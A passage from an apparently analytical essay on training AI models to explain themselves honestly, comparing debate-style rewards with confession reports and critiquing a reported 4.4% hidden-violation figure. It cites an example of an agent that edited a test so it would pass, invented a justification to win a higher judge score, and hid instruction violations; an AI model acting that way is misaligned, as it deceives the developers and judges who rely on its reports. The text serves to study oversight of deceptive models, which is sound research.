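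This reward has a major advantage over a debate verdict because it depends on what the model does rather than what an audience thinks of its reasons. Trainers could use it alongside debate, with the critic checking whether a reason is acceptable and true and the simulator checking whether it predicts behaviour. But it rewards honesty about bad reasons as much as about good ones. Hase and Potts point out that a model trained this way may still defer to the professor.

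### Rewarding a separate confession

The confessions training that OpenAI described in December 2025 has a similar aim, but it relies on a judge to score the model's separate report on its own conduct. An admission in this report can't lower the reward for the main answer, and the earlier example of the judge's votes shows why that matters. The invented story about the rounding rule earned 0.875 and the blunt admission 0.375, so being honest in the justification lowered the agent's reward by 0.5. With a confession, the agent can keep the 0.875 for its story and earn a further reward for admitting in the report that it changed the test just to make it pass. The agent then has no incentive to lie in the report, but it also has no new incentive to tell the truth in the justification, so a developer who reads only the justification is no better off.

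OpenAI's figure of 4.4% for violations that the model didn't admit combines how often the model breaks its instructions with how often it hides a violation. A model that breaks its instructions 40% of the time and hides 11% of the violations would get the same figure as one that breaks them 5% of the time and hides 88%. The share of violations that the model hides is more informative than the combined figure for deciding whether to trust a confession.

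The report also addresses a narrower question than faithfulness, namely whether the model followed its instructions. A judge can often check that against the record, but an agent could honestly admit that it edited a forbidden file and still be wrong about why. A judge with no evidence about the cause can't reward the right explanation any more reliably in a confession than in a debate.

Trainers who combined debate with confessions would have to hide the confession from the critic during training, even though it might be the best evidence available. If the critic could quote the confession, each admission would help the critic win, and the proposer would lose reward for being honest. After training, developers could compare the justification with the confession and investigate any contradictions.
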